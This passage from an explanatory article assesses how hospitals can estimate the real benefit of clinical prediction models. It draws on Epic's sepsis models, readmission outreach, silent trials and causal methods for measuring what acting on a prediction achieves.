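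The nurse's model could easily have this fault. The final codes for a stay probably help predict readmission, but the nurse calls the next morning, often before the codes are final. A PPV measured with those codes would be too high.

### Warnings after treatment has begun

Information can reach the record on time and still be useless for a warning. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders blood cultures, antibiotics or a test for lactate, a substance that builds up when organs lack oxygen. A model that uses those orders may flag the right patient, but only after the doctor already suspects sepsis.

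Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic health records, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, but University of Michigan researchers found 0.63 when they tested the model on nearly 40,000 hospital stays. According to the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the model flagged almost one patient in five, and only 12% of those had sepsis. Epic had developed the model using the time the clinician intervened as the onset of sepsis, so the model learned to predict sepsis at about the time doctors recognised it.

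Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much this matters. They scored the model three times on 77,582 stays at the same hospital, 4.9% of them with sepsis, each time leaving out more of the later predictions. The last two columns below are calculated from their sensitivity and PPV. Net benefit assumes a 10% threshold, at which nine unnecessary evaluations cancel out the benefit of finding one case.

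| Predictions counted | AUROC | PPV | Sensitivity | Cases found per 1,000 stays | Net benefit per 1,000 stays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, until discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% | 38 | 16 |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 8% | 38% | 18 | −5 |
| Before the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 5% | 20% | 10 | −11 |

An estimate based on the first row would credit the model with almost four times as many cases as it found before doctors began to act. It would also show a gain where the hospital would do better to ignore the model. The second row shows the usual way to test a sepsis model, but it still overstates the model's benefit because in 85% of sepsis cases doctors had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the criteria.

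Part of the fall in AUROC occurs because prediction is harder early in a stay, when the record holds less information. The record held a median of 22 clinical orders at the first sign of treatment and 79 when the patient met the criteria. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores and past visits but no orders, and its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. The AUROC of Epic's model fell further. Epic's model used antibiotics as an input, which probably made it more dependent on what doctors had already decided.

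The third row may be too harsh in some cases. American hospitals have an incentive to test for sepsis early, and some routinely order lactate tests, so a warning that follows a routine test could still give the doctor new information.

Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, distinguish a model's reliance on clinicians' orders from leakage. An order already in the record when the model makes its prediction passes every check on timing, but a hospital that wants a warning before the order is placed can't count on having it. They cite work on about 42.9 million hospital stays in which models using only administrative data and the care team's activity performed nearly as well as models using the full record. A model that relies on the care team's activity may also do worse in a hospital whose staff order tests at different times or for different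 reasons.

Yang and colleagues want developers to answer two questions before deployment: whether the information that makes a model accurate is available when staff most need help, and whether the model stays accurate when those conditions change. The developer states the stage of care at which staff will use the model and chooses in advance an observable sign that staff have recognized the problem, such as the first note of suspicion or the first test order. The developer then measures the model's accuracy before that sign appears and repeats the test with other signs.

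Supporting a claim that a model detected a change before the clinicians did requires more work. Reviewers have to judge each record as it stood at the time, without seeing the model's output or what happened next. For a patient on the third day after pancreatic surgery, for example, they would see only the results available by six in the morning. Reviewers can do this on a sample, but it still takes expert time. The framework is a proposal, so hospitals will find few models that have passed it.

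### The updated sepsis model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still had the first. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested the second version on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems, using scores from live operation (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026).

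The AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92, depending on the health system. When the researchers counted only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, it was still 0.80 to 0.90, and the median correct warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that order. The results also supported Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86. A model's accuracy therefore does not always fall as the first version's did, and a hospital cannot infer one version's accuracy from the other's.

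The headline sensitivity of 60% still needs correcting because it leaves out some sepsis cases. In the first hour, the model gives no reliable score until a blood count is available, so the study excluded patients who met the criteria in that hour without one. These patients made up 10% to 30% of all sepsis cases. At Michigan, where the share was 30%, the model could warn about 60% of the remaining 70%, or 42% of all cases. Applying the 60% figure to all of the hospital's sepsis cases would overstate the number found by more than 40%.

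### What counts as a case?

PPV also depends on who decides which patients had the event. The first version of Epic's sepsis model was trained on cases that hospitals had billed as sepsis. Karandeep Singh, who worked on the Michigan study, objected that "people bill differently across services and hospitals", so a model trained on bills partly learns billing habits.

Newer studies mostly use Sepsis-3, a consensus definition that researchers can apply to records automatically. It requires signs of failing organs and a suspected infection. Wong and colleagues identify suspected infection by a culture order and at least two doses of antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis went untreated never counts as a case. If the model flags that patient, the study records a false positive, as with undiagnosed patients in the PAD simulation, even though a warning would have been most valuable for that patient.

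The definition can also make the model look more accurate than it is. A doctor who sees an alert may order a culture and antibiotics, and those orders count towards classifying the patient as a case. Wong and colleagues consider this effect small because sepsis rates did not change and the hospitals had already been using alerts from the first version.

The time of onset is as uncertain as the diagnosis. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases and said when they would start antibiotics, which was on average 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset. In two of the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, the median warning came 1.9 and 4.2 hours before that onset, which would have been too late to help these clinicians. But survey respondents know that something is wrong with the patient, so they may decide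 sooner than staff on a busy ward.

The usual standard is chart review, in which clinicians read the record and decide whether the patient had the condition. This is slow, but a hospital can review just a sample. Suppose a model flags 1,000 past patients and billing codes confirm 150 of them, for a PPV of 15%. Reviewers then read 100 of the flagged charts and find 22 true cases. The better estimate of the PPV is 22%, although with only 100 charts the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 30%.

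Readmission is easier to define because the admission has a date. But a hospital's own records miss patients who return to a different hospital, which makes the nurse's PPV look lower than it is.

### How many alerts does each success take?

The readmission model scores each patient once, but the Epic model produces a new score every 15 minutes, so a hospital can count its successes per stay or per prediction. A per-stay count treats the model as successful if its highest score before the onset of sepsis was above the threshold. It ignores all the other scores, although staff receive the alerts one at a time.

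Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, compared patient-level and prediction-level evaluation on 31,951 stays at three Boston-area hospitals, 3.3% of them with sepsis. They used the second version of Epic's sepsis model at a threshold of 25.

| Method | AUROC | False alerts for each true one |
|---|---|---|
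| Per stay | 0.86 | 6 |
| Per prediction | 0.62 | 24 |
| Per prediction, with alerts muted for eight hours after each one | 0.53 | not reported |

If it takes ten minutes to evaluate a patient, each true alert takes 70 minutes of staff time by the per-stay count and more than four hours by the other count. A financial projection based on the per-stay PPV would include less than a third of the work. Even by the per-stay count, the model flagged about 4,500 stays in 77 days, or 58 a day, and eight of those 58 involved sepsis.

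Tuttle and colleagues explain why the per-stay method makes the model look better than it is. For patients with sepsis, they took the highest score in the eight hours before onset, which excluded earlier false alerts for the same patients. For everyone else, they took the highest score of the whole stay, but those stays left little time for false alarms because their median length was 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for patients with sepsis.

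Hospitals mute alerts so that staff get fewer of them, but muting made the ranking hardly better than chance. If a patient triggers a false alert and later develops sepsis, muting can block the later alert that staff needed to see.

Wong and colleagues found the same gap in workload. Per stay, the PPV was 13% to 26%. When they asked whether sepsis followed within four hours of each prediction, it was 2% to 4%, and staff would have had to evaluate 24 to 69 alerts to find one case. But their AUROC per prediction was 0.75 to 0.86, much higher than the 0.62 in Boston. Their four health systems had adjusted the model to their own patients, unlike the Boston hospitals. Tuttle and colleagues also skipped the first two hours and averaged the results hour by hour, which removes any credit for predicting higher risk soon after arrival, when sepsis is most likely.

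Counting per prediction can overstate both false alerts and workload. An alert ten hours before onset counts as false when the window is four hours, although it might have helped. A team that has just examined a patient will not repeat the work 15 minutes later. When the window covers the whole stay, Wong and colleagues' figure drops to four to eight evaluations per case. The whole-stay window suits a hospital that adds flagged patients to a watch list.

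Results also vary with the evaluation method, even when the model and patients stay the same. *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics*, by Do, Rockenschaub and colleagues, reports tests of a model on 40,132 intensive care admissions in Berlin. The AUROC was 0.67 when they counted every hourly prediction and 0.61 when they took one prediction at a fixed time before onset. Using each patient's highest score gave about the same result as counting every hour, so that method does not always inflate measured performance. The effect depends on how many hours of scores the patients with and without sepsis contribute.

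The useful figures for estimating value are the number of alerts staff would have to answer each day, after any muting, and the number of cases those alerts would reveal in time to act.

### Other years and other hospitals

Patients, treatments and record systems change after a model's training data end. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Ötles, Oh and colleagues (2021) measured how this affected a model that predicts infection with *Clostridioides difficile*, a bacterium that many patients catch in hospital. They trained the model on Michigan admissions from 2013 to 2017, tested it on past records from 2019–20, and then ran it live on 26,864 hospital stays over the next twelve months.

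The AUROC fell from 0.778 to 0.767, well within the range of chance. The Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and what happened, rose from 0.163 to 0.189, which is clearly worse. The model still ranked patients about as well, but its probabilities had shifted, so a hospital that flags everyone above a fixed score would flag a different number of patients than it had planned.

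The researchers tested whether time or the data feed caused the gap in performance. Their training data came from a research database that receives information a day to a week late, after several rounds of processing. Daily predictions cannot wait that long, so they built a separate feed with a delay of under eight hours. Once the research database had caught up, they extracted the same twelve months again and compared the model's performance on the two versions. The difference between the live and re-extracted data shows the effect of the feed, and the difference between the re-extracted data and the previous year's shows the effect of time. Most of the gap came from the feed, even though the live year fell during the pandemic.

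Sun, Depraetere and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning–Based Prediction Models for Different Clinical Risks in Different Hospitals*, made a similar comparison in three German hospitals, using models for delirium, sepsis and acute kidney injury. Most of the team worked for the company that supplied the models. The table shows their results alongside the others. The last row covers a model described in *The silent trial* for detecting blocked kidneys in images of infants.

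| Model | AUROC in the earlier test | AUROC in the later test | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *C. difficile*, Michigan | 0.778 | 0.767 | Live data, a year later |
| Three German models, at discharge | 0.948 | 0.942 | Live data, same hospitals |
| The same German models | 0.942 | 0.863 | Another hospital's patients |
| Sepsis in intensive care | 0.84 | 0.67 | Berlin instead of Boston |
| Blocked kidneys in infants | 0.90 | 0.50 | Live patients and images |

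The *C. difficile* and German models lost little performance when they went live in the hospitals where they were trained, but the models that moved to another hospital lost much more. The infant kidney model's performance dropped the most, and its developers found out why when they ran it silently on live patients. Part of the drop in Berlin may come from how sepsis was defined. The Berlin data had no culture results, so Do and colleagues inferred infection from three days of antibiotics.

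The German results also show that AUROC depends heavily on when the prediction is made. It was 0.94 at discharge, which is too late to prevent delirium during the stay. At the end of the first day, when staff could still act, it averaged 0.83, both on past records and live. A projection based on the discharge figure would be off by much more than the 0.006 lost when the model went live.

Cutoff scores don't transfer well between hospitals either. Wong and colleagues found that catching 60% of the sepsis cases they studied required a cutoff score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, in Atlanta. If Michigan had used Emory's cutoff, it would have caught less than 60% of its cases.

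### Running the model silently

Silent deployment lets a hospital test the live data feed and measure the model's local PPV, calibration and number of flags per day before staff see any scores and a bad prediction can put a patient at risk.

The infant kidney model had an AUROC of 0.50 on live patients, which is no better than chance, so simulations on the old images would have projected a benefit that did not exist. The team found that the infants' ages, the side of the blocked kidney and the image format all differed from the training data. After they corrected for these differences, the AUROC was 0.85 to 0.91 in two further sets of silent data.

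The length of the silent period depends on how many flagged patients the hospital needs to observe. The nurse has time for four calls a day, so the model flags four patients a day. To measure a PPV of about 30% to within five percentage points, the hospital needs some 320 flagged patients, which takes 16 weeks, plus 30 days to see who returns. To measure it to within three points, it needs about 900, which takes most of a year. The extra precision matters because a PPV of 27% instead of 30% cut the programme's five-year gain from $188,000 to about $13,000. Sepsis is quicker to test. The Boston hospitals recorded 1,049 cases in 77 days of running the Epic model silently. Some conditions also vary with the season, which is a reason to run the model silently for a full year, as Ötles and colleagues did.

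In practice, silent periods are often shorter. *Systematic review and longitudinal analysis of implementing Artificial Intelligence*, which covers models that predict deterioration in adult hospital patients, found that they lasted from two weeks to ten months, with an average of 4.4 months. Only two of the groups it reviewed reported the same accuracy measures before and after they put a model into use, so most published work does not show how much accuracy changed.

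*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found no formal guidelines for running silent trials. Another review, *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, reports that terms and reporting vary widely. According to a vendor's summary, OwnYourAI's *A Scoping Review of Silent Trials for Medical Artificial Intelligence*, the scoping review covered 75 silent evaluations, many of which reported AUROC but overlooked the staff who would use the model. Those evaluations would leave out much of what a value estimate needs, such as alerts per day. Project CANAIRI is now writing guidance, and its leader wants silent trials to become mandatory, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*.

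Silent deployment requires the hospital to build the live data feed first, as Ötles and colleagues did, and the feed is a large part of the set-up cost. The hospital therefore learns the model's true PPV only after spending much of the money that the projection was supposed to help it decide whether to spend. Testing on past records is still a useful way to reject bad models early, provided the analysts rebuild each record as it stood at the moment of prediction.

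A silent run also cannot measure anything that depends on how people respond, such as how many alerts staff would read. *AI as an intervention* treats silent trials as a way to see how a model behaves under new conditions, and randomized trials as the way to measure effects on patients.

One advantage of nobody acting on the predictions is that the outcomes remain those of ordinary care. Once the nurse starts calling, 27 of the 300 patients who would have returned stay at home and are recorded as false positives. The measured PPV drops from 30% to 27.3% because the programme is working. Someone monitoring the model could mistake this for drift, so the hospital should keep the silent PPV as a reference and expect the live figure to be somewhat lower.

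## Will acting on the prediction change what happens to the patient?

Neither past records nor a silent run can show the assumed effect of acting on the scores, because nobody acts on them in either. The effect has to come from another source, and the estimate depends heavily on which value is chosen. For the readmission nurse, the effects used in published studies gave estimates from 10 to 36 averted readmissions a year.

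### Where does the assumed effect come from?

In published estimates, researchers usually take the effect of acting on a prediction from a trial done elsewhere, as Jung and colleagues did for planning conversations, or from an average of many trials, and sometimes they guess it. Mišić and colleagues assumed a 10% effect, which they considered conservative because a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of others) had found an average of 18%.

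Whether 10% is conservative depends on how similar the pooled programmes are to the planned one. *Effectiveness of Transition Care Intervention Targeted to High-Risk Patients to Reduce Readmissions*, a trial protocol, notes that in a 2014 meta-analysis the programmes that worked were the most complex and needed the most resources. Most of the studies in that meta-analysis covered only particular groups of patients, such as those with heart failure or chronic lung disease.

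The nurse makes one telephone call, whereas Kaiser Permanente's hospitals in Northern California did much more for patients with a predicted risk of 25% or more (Marafino, Schuler and colleagues, 2020, *A Causal Machine Learning Framework for Predicting Preventable Hospital Readmissions*). A case manager met the patient at the bedside, telephoned within 48 hours of discharge, arranged a doctor's appointment for the first week and then telephoned at least weekly for a month. The case manager called patients at 45% or more every other day in the first week. A hospital that uses the effect of such a programme to estimate the effect of a single call is assuming that one call works as well as five or more conversations.

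The share of readmissions that are preventable limits what any programme can achieve. *Effective hospital readmission prediction models using machine-learned features* cites studies that put this share anywhere from 10% to 60%. If it is 30%, the nurse's assumed 15% means that a call prevents half of the preventable readmissions, and if it is only 10%, the assumed 15% is impossible.

An effect may not carry over from one programme to another, even within the same organisation. *Impactability Modeling for Reducing Medicare Accountable Care Organization Payments and Hospital Events* (Smith, Yu and colleagues, 2022) studied two programmes at UW Health in Wisconsin. The older one gave each patient a nurse and a social worker, who contacted the patient about three times a month. The newer one also took patients at moderate risk, and gave each patient a nurse in a primary care clinic, who contacted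 the patient about once a month.

Patients in the older programme had 80 fewer unplanned hospital visits and stays per 100 people over a year than similar patients outside it. In the newer programme the estimated difference was zero, with a confidence interval from 43 more to 44 fewer. A projection for the newer programme based on the older one's results would have predicted a reduction of 80 when the estimate was zero. Neither comparison was randomized, so the estimate of 80 may also have been too high.

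Acting on the prediction can also make the patient's outcome worse. Mišić and colleagues acknowledge that a clinician might change a patient's care in a way that causes a readmission.

### High risk is not high benefit

Choosing the patients with the highest risk makes sense if the service prevents the same share of events at every level of risk. A phone call that prevents 15% of readmissions, for example, helps most among the patients most likely to be readmitted. But the sickest patients may come back because their disease is advancing, which a call cannot change, while someone less ill may come back because of a prescription mix-up that a call could fix.

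Suppose the nurse has 1,000 calls to make, everybody answers, and there are two groups of 1,000 patients to choose from.

| | Very ill patients | Moderately ill patients |
|---|---|---|
| Would return within 30 days | 400 | 200 |
| Share of those readmissions that a call prevents | 5% | 25% |
| Readmissions averted by calling this group | 20 | 50 |
| Projection that assumes 15% for everyone | 60 | 30 |

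If a nurse calls the very ill patients flagged by a risk model, the PPV is 40% and the calls avert 20 readmissions. Calling the moderately ill patients instead averts 50, although the PPV is only 20%. A projection that assumes a single effect for all patients ranks these two choices in the wrong order. Net benefit would also rank them wrongly, because it gives every true positive the same value.

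An earlier analysis had suggested that Kaiser's programme worked somewhat less well for patients at higher risk. Marafino and colleagues used data on about 1.5 million Kaiser hospital stays from 2010 to 2018, before and after the programme began, to estimate how much it would lower each patient's risk. They concluded that choosing patients by expected benefit could prevent nearly four times as many readmissions a year as choosing them by predicted risk.

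Kaiser did not run the programme that way, so nobody has observed this gain. Patients below 25% received only usual care under the programme's rule, so any part of the gain that comes from them is extrapolated from sicker patients.

A randomized trial makes such a comparison more reliable because it assigns treatment at random. *The High-benefit Approach* (Inoue, 2025) describes an analysis of a large trial of intensive blood pressure treatment. The treatment lowered the risk of cardiovascular disease by 1.65 percentage points among people with a systolic pressure of 130 or more, whom doctors would normally treat as high-risk, and by 9.36 points among people whose estimated benefit was above zero.

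Part of that gap comes from how the groups were defined, since one consists of the people for whom the analysis had estimated a benefit. The 9.36 is an average per person treated, and the total number of events averted also depends on how many people each rule selects. A test on new patients would show how much of the advantage remains.

UW Health tried a benefit score on new patients. The score uses characteristics such as liver disease, dementia and missed appointments to predict how much a year of case management will reduce what Medicare pays for a patient. In the older programme, patients with high scores had 117 fewer hospital events per 100 people than similar patients outside the programme, and those with low scores had 9 fewer. But the researchers had developed the score on 69% of those patients.

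In the newer programme, high-risk patients with high scores had 65 fewer events per 100, with a confidence interval from 1 to 128. Payments, which the score was built to predict, did not clearly fall. Moderate-risk patients with high scores had 72 more events than similar patients outside the programme, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Smith and colleagues conclude that the score may be useful only for patients like those on whom they developed it.

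A hospital that has never offered the service cannot build a benefit score, because it has no treated patients to learn from. Before launch it usually has only predicted risk. But clinicians can read a sample of flagged patients' records and count how many have a problem the planned service could solve.

### Patients chosen at their worst improve anyway

The Camden Coalition, a health care organisation in New Jersey, ran one of the best-known American programmes for people who are often in hospital. After discharge, a team of nurses, social workers and community health workers visited patients at home, went with them to doctors' appointments and helped them apply for benefits. Other cities copied the programme. Until 2020, the evidence for it was a comparison of 36 participants' spending before and after the programme, and a study that compared 149 participants at four other sites with similar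 patients who were not in it.

Between 2014 and 2017, staff randomly assigned 800 hospital patients to the programme or to usual care. All of them had at least one other admission in the previous six months, at least two chronic conditions, and further difficulties such as homelessness, addiction or taking many medicines. Patients in the programme received an average of 7.6 home visits and 8.8 telephone calls. The table gives the results for the 180 days after discharge.

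| | Programme | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a readmission | 62.3% | 61.7% |
| Readmissions per patient | 1.52 | 1.54 |
| Days in hospital per patient | 9.4 | 10.0 |
| Payments to hospitals per patient | $18,130 | $17,650 |

The programme made no measurable difference to readmissions. After adjustment for patients' characteristics, the rate was 0.8 percentage points higher with the programme, with a confidence interval from 6 points lower to 7.6 points higher.

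The share of the programme's patients with a hospital admission fell by 38 percentage points between the six months before enrolment and the six months after, but it fell by a similar amount in the usual-care group. Only people with an admission in the previous six months could enrol, so the share started at 100% and could not rise. Without the usual-care group, the programme would have looked very successful. But the share in the six months after enrolment was 29 points higher than in the period from 12 to 18 months before enrolment, and that comparison would have made the programme look harmful.

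When a programme selects people because of a recent crisis, their admissions fall afterwards even if the programme has no effect. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Suppose 1,000 people each have a 20% chance of a hospital stay in any half-year. About 200 of them have one between January and June, and a programme enrols those 200. Between July and December, about 40 of the 200 have another stay, so the number of people admitted has fallen by 80%. Real patients differ in their underlying risk, so the fall is usually smaller.

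This error does not affect a PPV that the hospital measures properly, because the PPV counts what happened after the model made its prediction. But it can badly distort the assumed effect if that figure comes from a vendor's case study or another hospital's before-and-after report. A hospital should ask whether the figure came from a comparison with similar patients who did not receive the service, because otherwise it is not evidence of an effect.

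The Camden result also shows that a trial in one group of patients may be a poor guide to the effect in another. Its confidence interval excludes a reduction of more than about a tenth, whereas earlier trials of care after discharge found reductions of 15% to 45% in Medicare patients. The Camden patients were younger, had more varied needs and had used hospitals nearly twice as much as those in most of the successful trials.

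*Predictive analytics and tailored interventions improve clinical outcomes in older adults* reports a trial in which predictions and tailored help led to 53% fewer readmissions over 180 days. But only 10.5% of the control group had a readmission, a sixth of Camden's rate, and the result depends on 14 readmissions among 11 patients in the intervention group and 32 among 18 in the control group. A hospital planning such a service could cite the Camden trial to estimate an effect of about zero, or this one to estimate that readmissions would fall by about half.

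Some of the Camden patients may have benefited from the programme. *Hospital Readmissions by Variation in Engagement in the Health Care Hotspotting Trial* (Yang, Wiest and colleagues, 2023) used a model to predict, using only facts known before the random assignment, which patients would take an active part. Among the fifth of patients most likely to do so, 19.0% of programme patients had a readmission within 30 days, compared with 31.2% under usual care.

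These patients had fewer previous admissions than the rest and no recent arrests, which fits the idea that the hardest cases benefit least. The finding is tentative because the top fifth contained only 156 people, the study tested six outcomes at several cut-offs, and Coalition staff led it. The researchers also fitted the model to the behaviour of the programme patients, so it may be slightly better at picking out people who did well in that group than in the other.

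### How can a model bring about what it predicts?

A model learns from patients whom doctors were already treating, so a low predicted risk may be the result of good care. Suppose 200 frail patients all receive home visits, which cut their risk of returning to hospital from 40% to 20%. A model trained on their records will predict a 20% risk. If the hospital then gives visits only to patients with a predicted risk above 25%, these patients lose theirs, and 80 of them return instead of 40. The prediction was correct for patients who receive visits, but the hospital mistook it for their risk without visits.

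The damage can be harder to see when a hospital gives a treatment to the patients with the best predicted outcome, as it might with scarce ventilators in a pandemic. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) works through a hypothetical case of radiotherapy for patients near the end of life:

1. A cancer centre wants to give radiotherapy to fewer of these patients because of its side effects. It decides to keep treating those who are likely to live longest.
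2. Researchers use past records to train a model that predicts six-month survival from the growth rate of the tumour. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, and the model predicts this correctly.
3. The centre stops treating patients with fast-growing tumours.
4. Fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy than slow-growing ones, so the patients who lose the treatment are the ones it was helping.
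5. They die even sooner. Because the model had given them a poor outlook, its predictions look at least as good as before.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a hospital treats 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing tumours. Six-month survival for slow-growing tumours is 60% with or without treatment. For fast-growing tumours, it is 40% with treatment and 20% without. If the hospital stops treating patients with fast-growing tumours, 20 more patients die within six months, yet the model's AUROC rises from 0.60 to 0.71.

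The paper proves that this pattern holds generally in a simple setting with two kinds of patient and a hospital that previously treated either everyone or no one. In that setting, if a treatment helps everyone and the hospital starts reserving it for patients with a good outlook, the AUROC never falls. In simulations, harmful policies sometimes raised the AUROC by more than 0.1 without unusually large treatment effects.

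The reverse happens when a hospital starts giving a helpful service to high-risk patients who previously had none. The AUROC then falls because the service is working, as does the nurse's PPV. In a real hospital, the AUROC can also fall because the patients or the data have changed, so a drop alone doesn't show that the service is working.

Calibration gives a better warning. In the radiotherapy example, the model predicts that 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours will survive, but only 20% do. In the same simple setting, van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model can stay well calibrated after launch only if it changed nobody's treatment or if the changes did not affect outcomes. But if the hospital responds by retraining the model on the new data, the new model will predict 20% and be well calibrated, and the hospital will go on withholding a treatment that works.

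### From the score to the treatment

Even a correct effect estimate applies only to patients who receive the service. Workflow simulations usually account for this with a percentage, such as the 80% of alerts that doctors read in the PAD tutorial. *Evaluating Prediction Model Impact Using Observational Data* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) argues that a percentage is not enough.

The paper divides the path from the model to the outcome into four steps. First, the clinician has to consider the model's recommendation, which takes more than installing the software. Second, the clinician decides what to do and may not follow the recommendation. Third, the patient either receives the intended treatment or does not. The fourth step is the outcome. The paper also defines five strategies that an evaluation could compare.

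| Strategy | Clinician's decision | Delivery of the treatment |
|---|---|---|
| No-model care | Made without the model | With the usual obstacles |
| Strict model-guided care | Always follows the model | Always happens |
| Clinician-modified care | May depart from the model | Always happens |
| Strict guidance with constraints | Always follows the model | With the usual obstacles |
| Modified care with constraints | May depart from the model | With the usual obstacles |

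A conventional decision curve describes strict model-guided care, but most hospitals would end up with modified care with constraints. Comparing strict model-guided care with no-model care introduces the model and also removes every refusal, delay and staff shortage. The projected value of the model then includes the benefit of solving problems that the model does not address.

Even well-funded programmes can struggle to see patients on time. Staff in the Camden programme aimed to visit each patient at home within five days of their return and get them a doctor's appointment within seven, but only 28% of patients had both on time.

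Departing from the model is not always bad, because a clinician may know something that the model does not. Yang and colleagues therefore do not rank the strategies. They cite an analysis of the HEART score, which doctors use for patients with chest pain. In that analysis, projected outcomes and costs varied with how often clinicians followed the score and whether they used other clinical information when they departed from it.

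The result depends on which patients clinicians follow the model for, as well as how often they follow it. In Yang and colleagues' example, a model recommends a treatment for everyone in two groups of equal size, and clinicians follow the advice 70% of the time overall. The treatment prevents a bad outcome in 20 of every 100 patients in the first group and in nobody in the second. If clinicians follow the advice for 90% of the first group and 50% of the second, there are four fewer bad outcomes per 100 patients across both groups than if the rates are reversed.

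The nurse's estimate has the same weakness. It assumes that the nurse reaches 60% of the 300 flagged patients who would return, and that a call prevents 15% of readmissions among those reached. Suppose a call prevents 25% of readmissions among the half of the 300 with medication mix-ups, but only 5% among the other half, whose problems a call rarely solves. The average effect is still 15%.

| Whom the nurse reaches | Muddled medicines | Other problems | Readmissions averted |
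|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups equally | 90 | 90 | 27 |
| Mostly those with muddled medicines | 135 | 45 | 36 |
| Mostly those with other problems | 45 | 135 | 18 |

The nurse reaches 180 patients in each case. Under the same valuation as the first estimate, the programme gains $302,000 a year in the best case and $41,000 in the worst.

Hospital records rarely show which case applies, even after launch. A doctor who orders the treatment that the model recommended may have chosen it without looking at the model. If the patient does not receive the treatment, the doctor may have disagreed or the patient may have refused. Yang and colleagues recommend recording whether the clinician used the recommendation, what treatment the clinician intended, what the patient received, and why the two treatments differed. A hospital can add these fields to the software before launch at little cost, but it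 cannot reconstruct the information later.

The framework is conceptual and includes no results from real hospitals. It also leaves out effects that do not result from individual decisions, such as closer monitoring of the whole ward once the system is in place.

### Can past records supply the effect?

A hospital that already gives the service to some patients can try to estimate the effect from its own records. The obvious comparison, between patients who had a call and those who did not, can show a benefit where there is none.

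Suppose the calls have no effect on readmissions. Of 1,000 high-risk patients, 300 return to hospital, 30 of them before the nurse has had a chance to call. The nurse calls half of the remaining 970. Of the 485 patients called, 135 return, or 27.8%. The 515 patients not called include the 30 who came back early, so 165 return, or 32.0%. From this comparison, the calls seem to prevent 13% of readmissions, close to the 15% in the nurse's estimate.

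Target trial emulation is a method for avoiding such errors. The analyst first writes down the randomized trial that would answer the question, including who could enter it, what each group would receive, when follow-up would start and which outcome would count. The analyst then searches the records for patients who fit each group from the same starting point. If follow-up starts at the call, and each called patient is compared with someone who was still at home then, both groups have 485 patients and 135 readmissions, so the false benefit disappears.

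Good timing cannot make the treated and untreated groups alike. Doctors may arrange calls for the patients who worry them most, which makes the calls look harmful, or for those who seem likely to cooperate, which makes the calls look useful. Analysts deal with this by comparing patients with similar records. This depends on two main assumptions, overlap and unconfoundedness, which Marafino and colleagues explain by imagining that each treated patient has a twin who did not get the service. Overlap means that such twins exist. Unconfoundedness means that the twins are alike, so that nothing missing from the records affects both whether a patient gets the service and what happens to that patient.

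In the Kaiser data, patients above the 25% threshold can be compared with similar untreated patients from the years before the programme began, because the researchers could work out what the earlier patients' risk scores would have been. For patients below the threshold, there are no similar treated patients in either period. The comparison across years also assumes that nothing else that affects readmissions changed in the meantime.

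Marafino and colleagues used a causal forest, a method that estimates effects for different kinds of patient. It divides patients into many small groups by their recorded characteristics, choosing the divisions that make the programme's effect differ most between groups. Within each group, it compares patients who had the programme with those who did not. It uses one part of the data to choose the groups and another to measure the effects, which makes it less likely to mistake a chance difference for a real one. It then averages the results over many such divisions.

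Using more data does not guarantee that matched patients are alike. Smith and colleagues started with 18,406 possible characteristics for each patient and still list unmeasured differences as a limitation. *Safe homecoming intervention after hospital discharge*, a Swedish study of people aged 75 or older, matched patients in a similar way and found a lower risk of readmission at 90 days. The evidence at other times was less clear, and the researchers call their findings exploratory, partly because of differences they could not measure.

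The same assumptions apply to counterfactual prediction, in which a model gives each patient a separate risk for each option, such as 30% without a call and 26% with one. These separate risks are more useful than a single one, and van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend such models for guiding treatment. Some newer models generate whole patient histories. In *Curiosity-0826-4B*, Nagarathnam, Benham and colleagues (2026) present one from Epic that can predict readmission, but they still call for tests of its usefulness in live care.

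If the hospital, or one much like it, already offers the service, the hospital can estimate the service's effect from records instead of guessing. The nurse's programme breaks even if calls prevent a little over 8% of readmissions. If a careful analysis of existing calls suggests 3%, the hospital has a good reason to stop. If it suggests 12%, that is some evidence for the programme, but differences between patients that the records don't show could easily account for the gap between 12% and 8%.

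Records from before the launch cannot show how clinicians will respond to the model. Yang and colleagues point out that this part of the estimate has to come from outside evidence or assumptions, no matter how good the analysis of the treatment is.

The hospital could also run its own trial, by calling some flagged patients and not others at random. But if the nurse reaches 60% of patients and a call prevents 15% of readmissions among those reached, the readmission rate falls only from 30% to 27.3%. The hospital would need about 4,400 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. At 1,000 calls a year, the trial would take more than four years.

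## How close have estimates come to results after deployment?

Researchers have rarely published a forecast for a model and then measured the result. The clearest case where they did is the HEART score, a model that doctors can add up by hand. Emergency doctors use it for patients with chest pain, giving 0, 1 or 2 points each for the patient's history, electrocardiogram, age, risk factors and troponin, a blood marker of heart damage. Patients with 0 to 3 points can go home without further tests, those with 4 to 6 should be observed and have non-invasive tests, and those with 7 or more should have prompt invasive tests.

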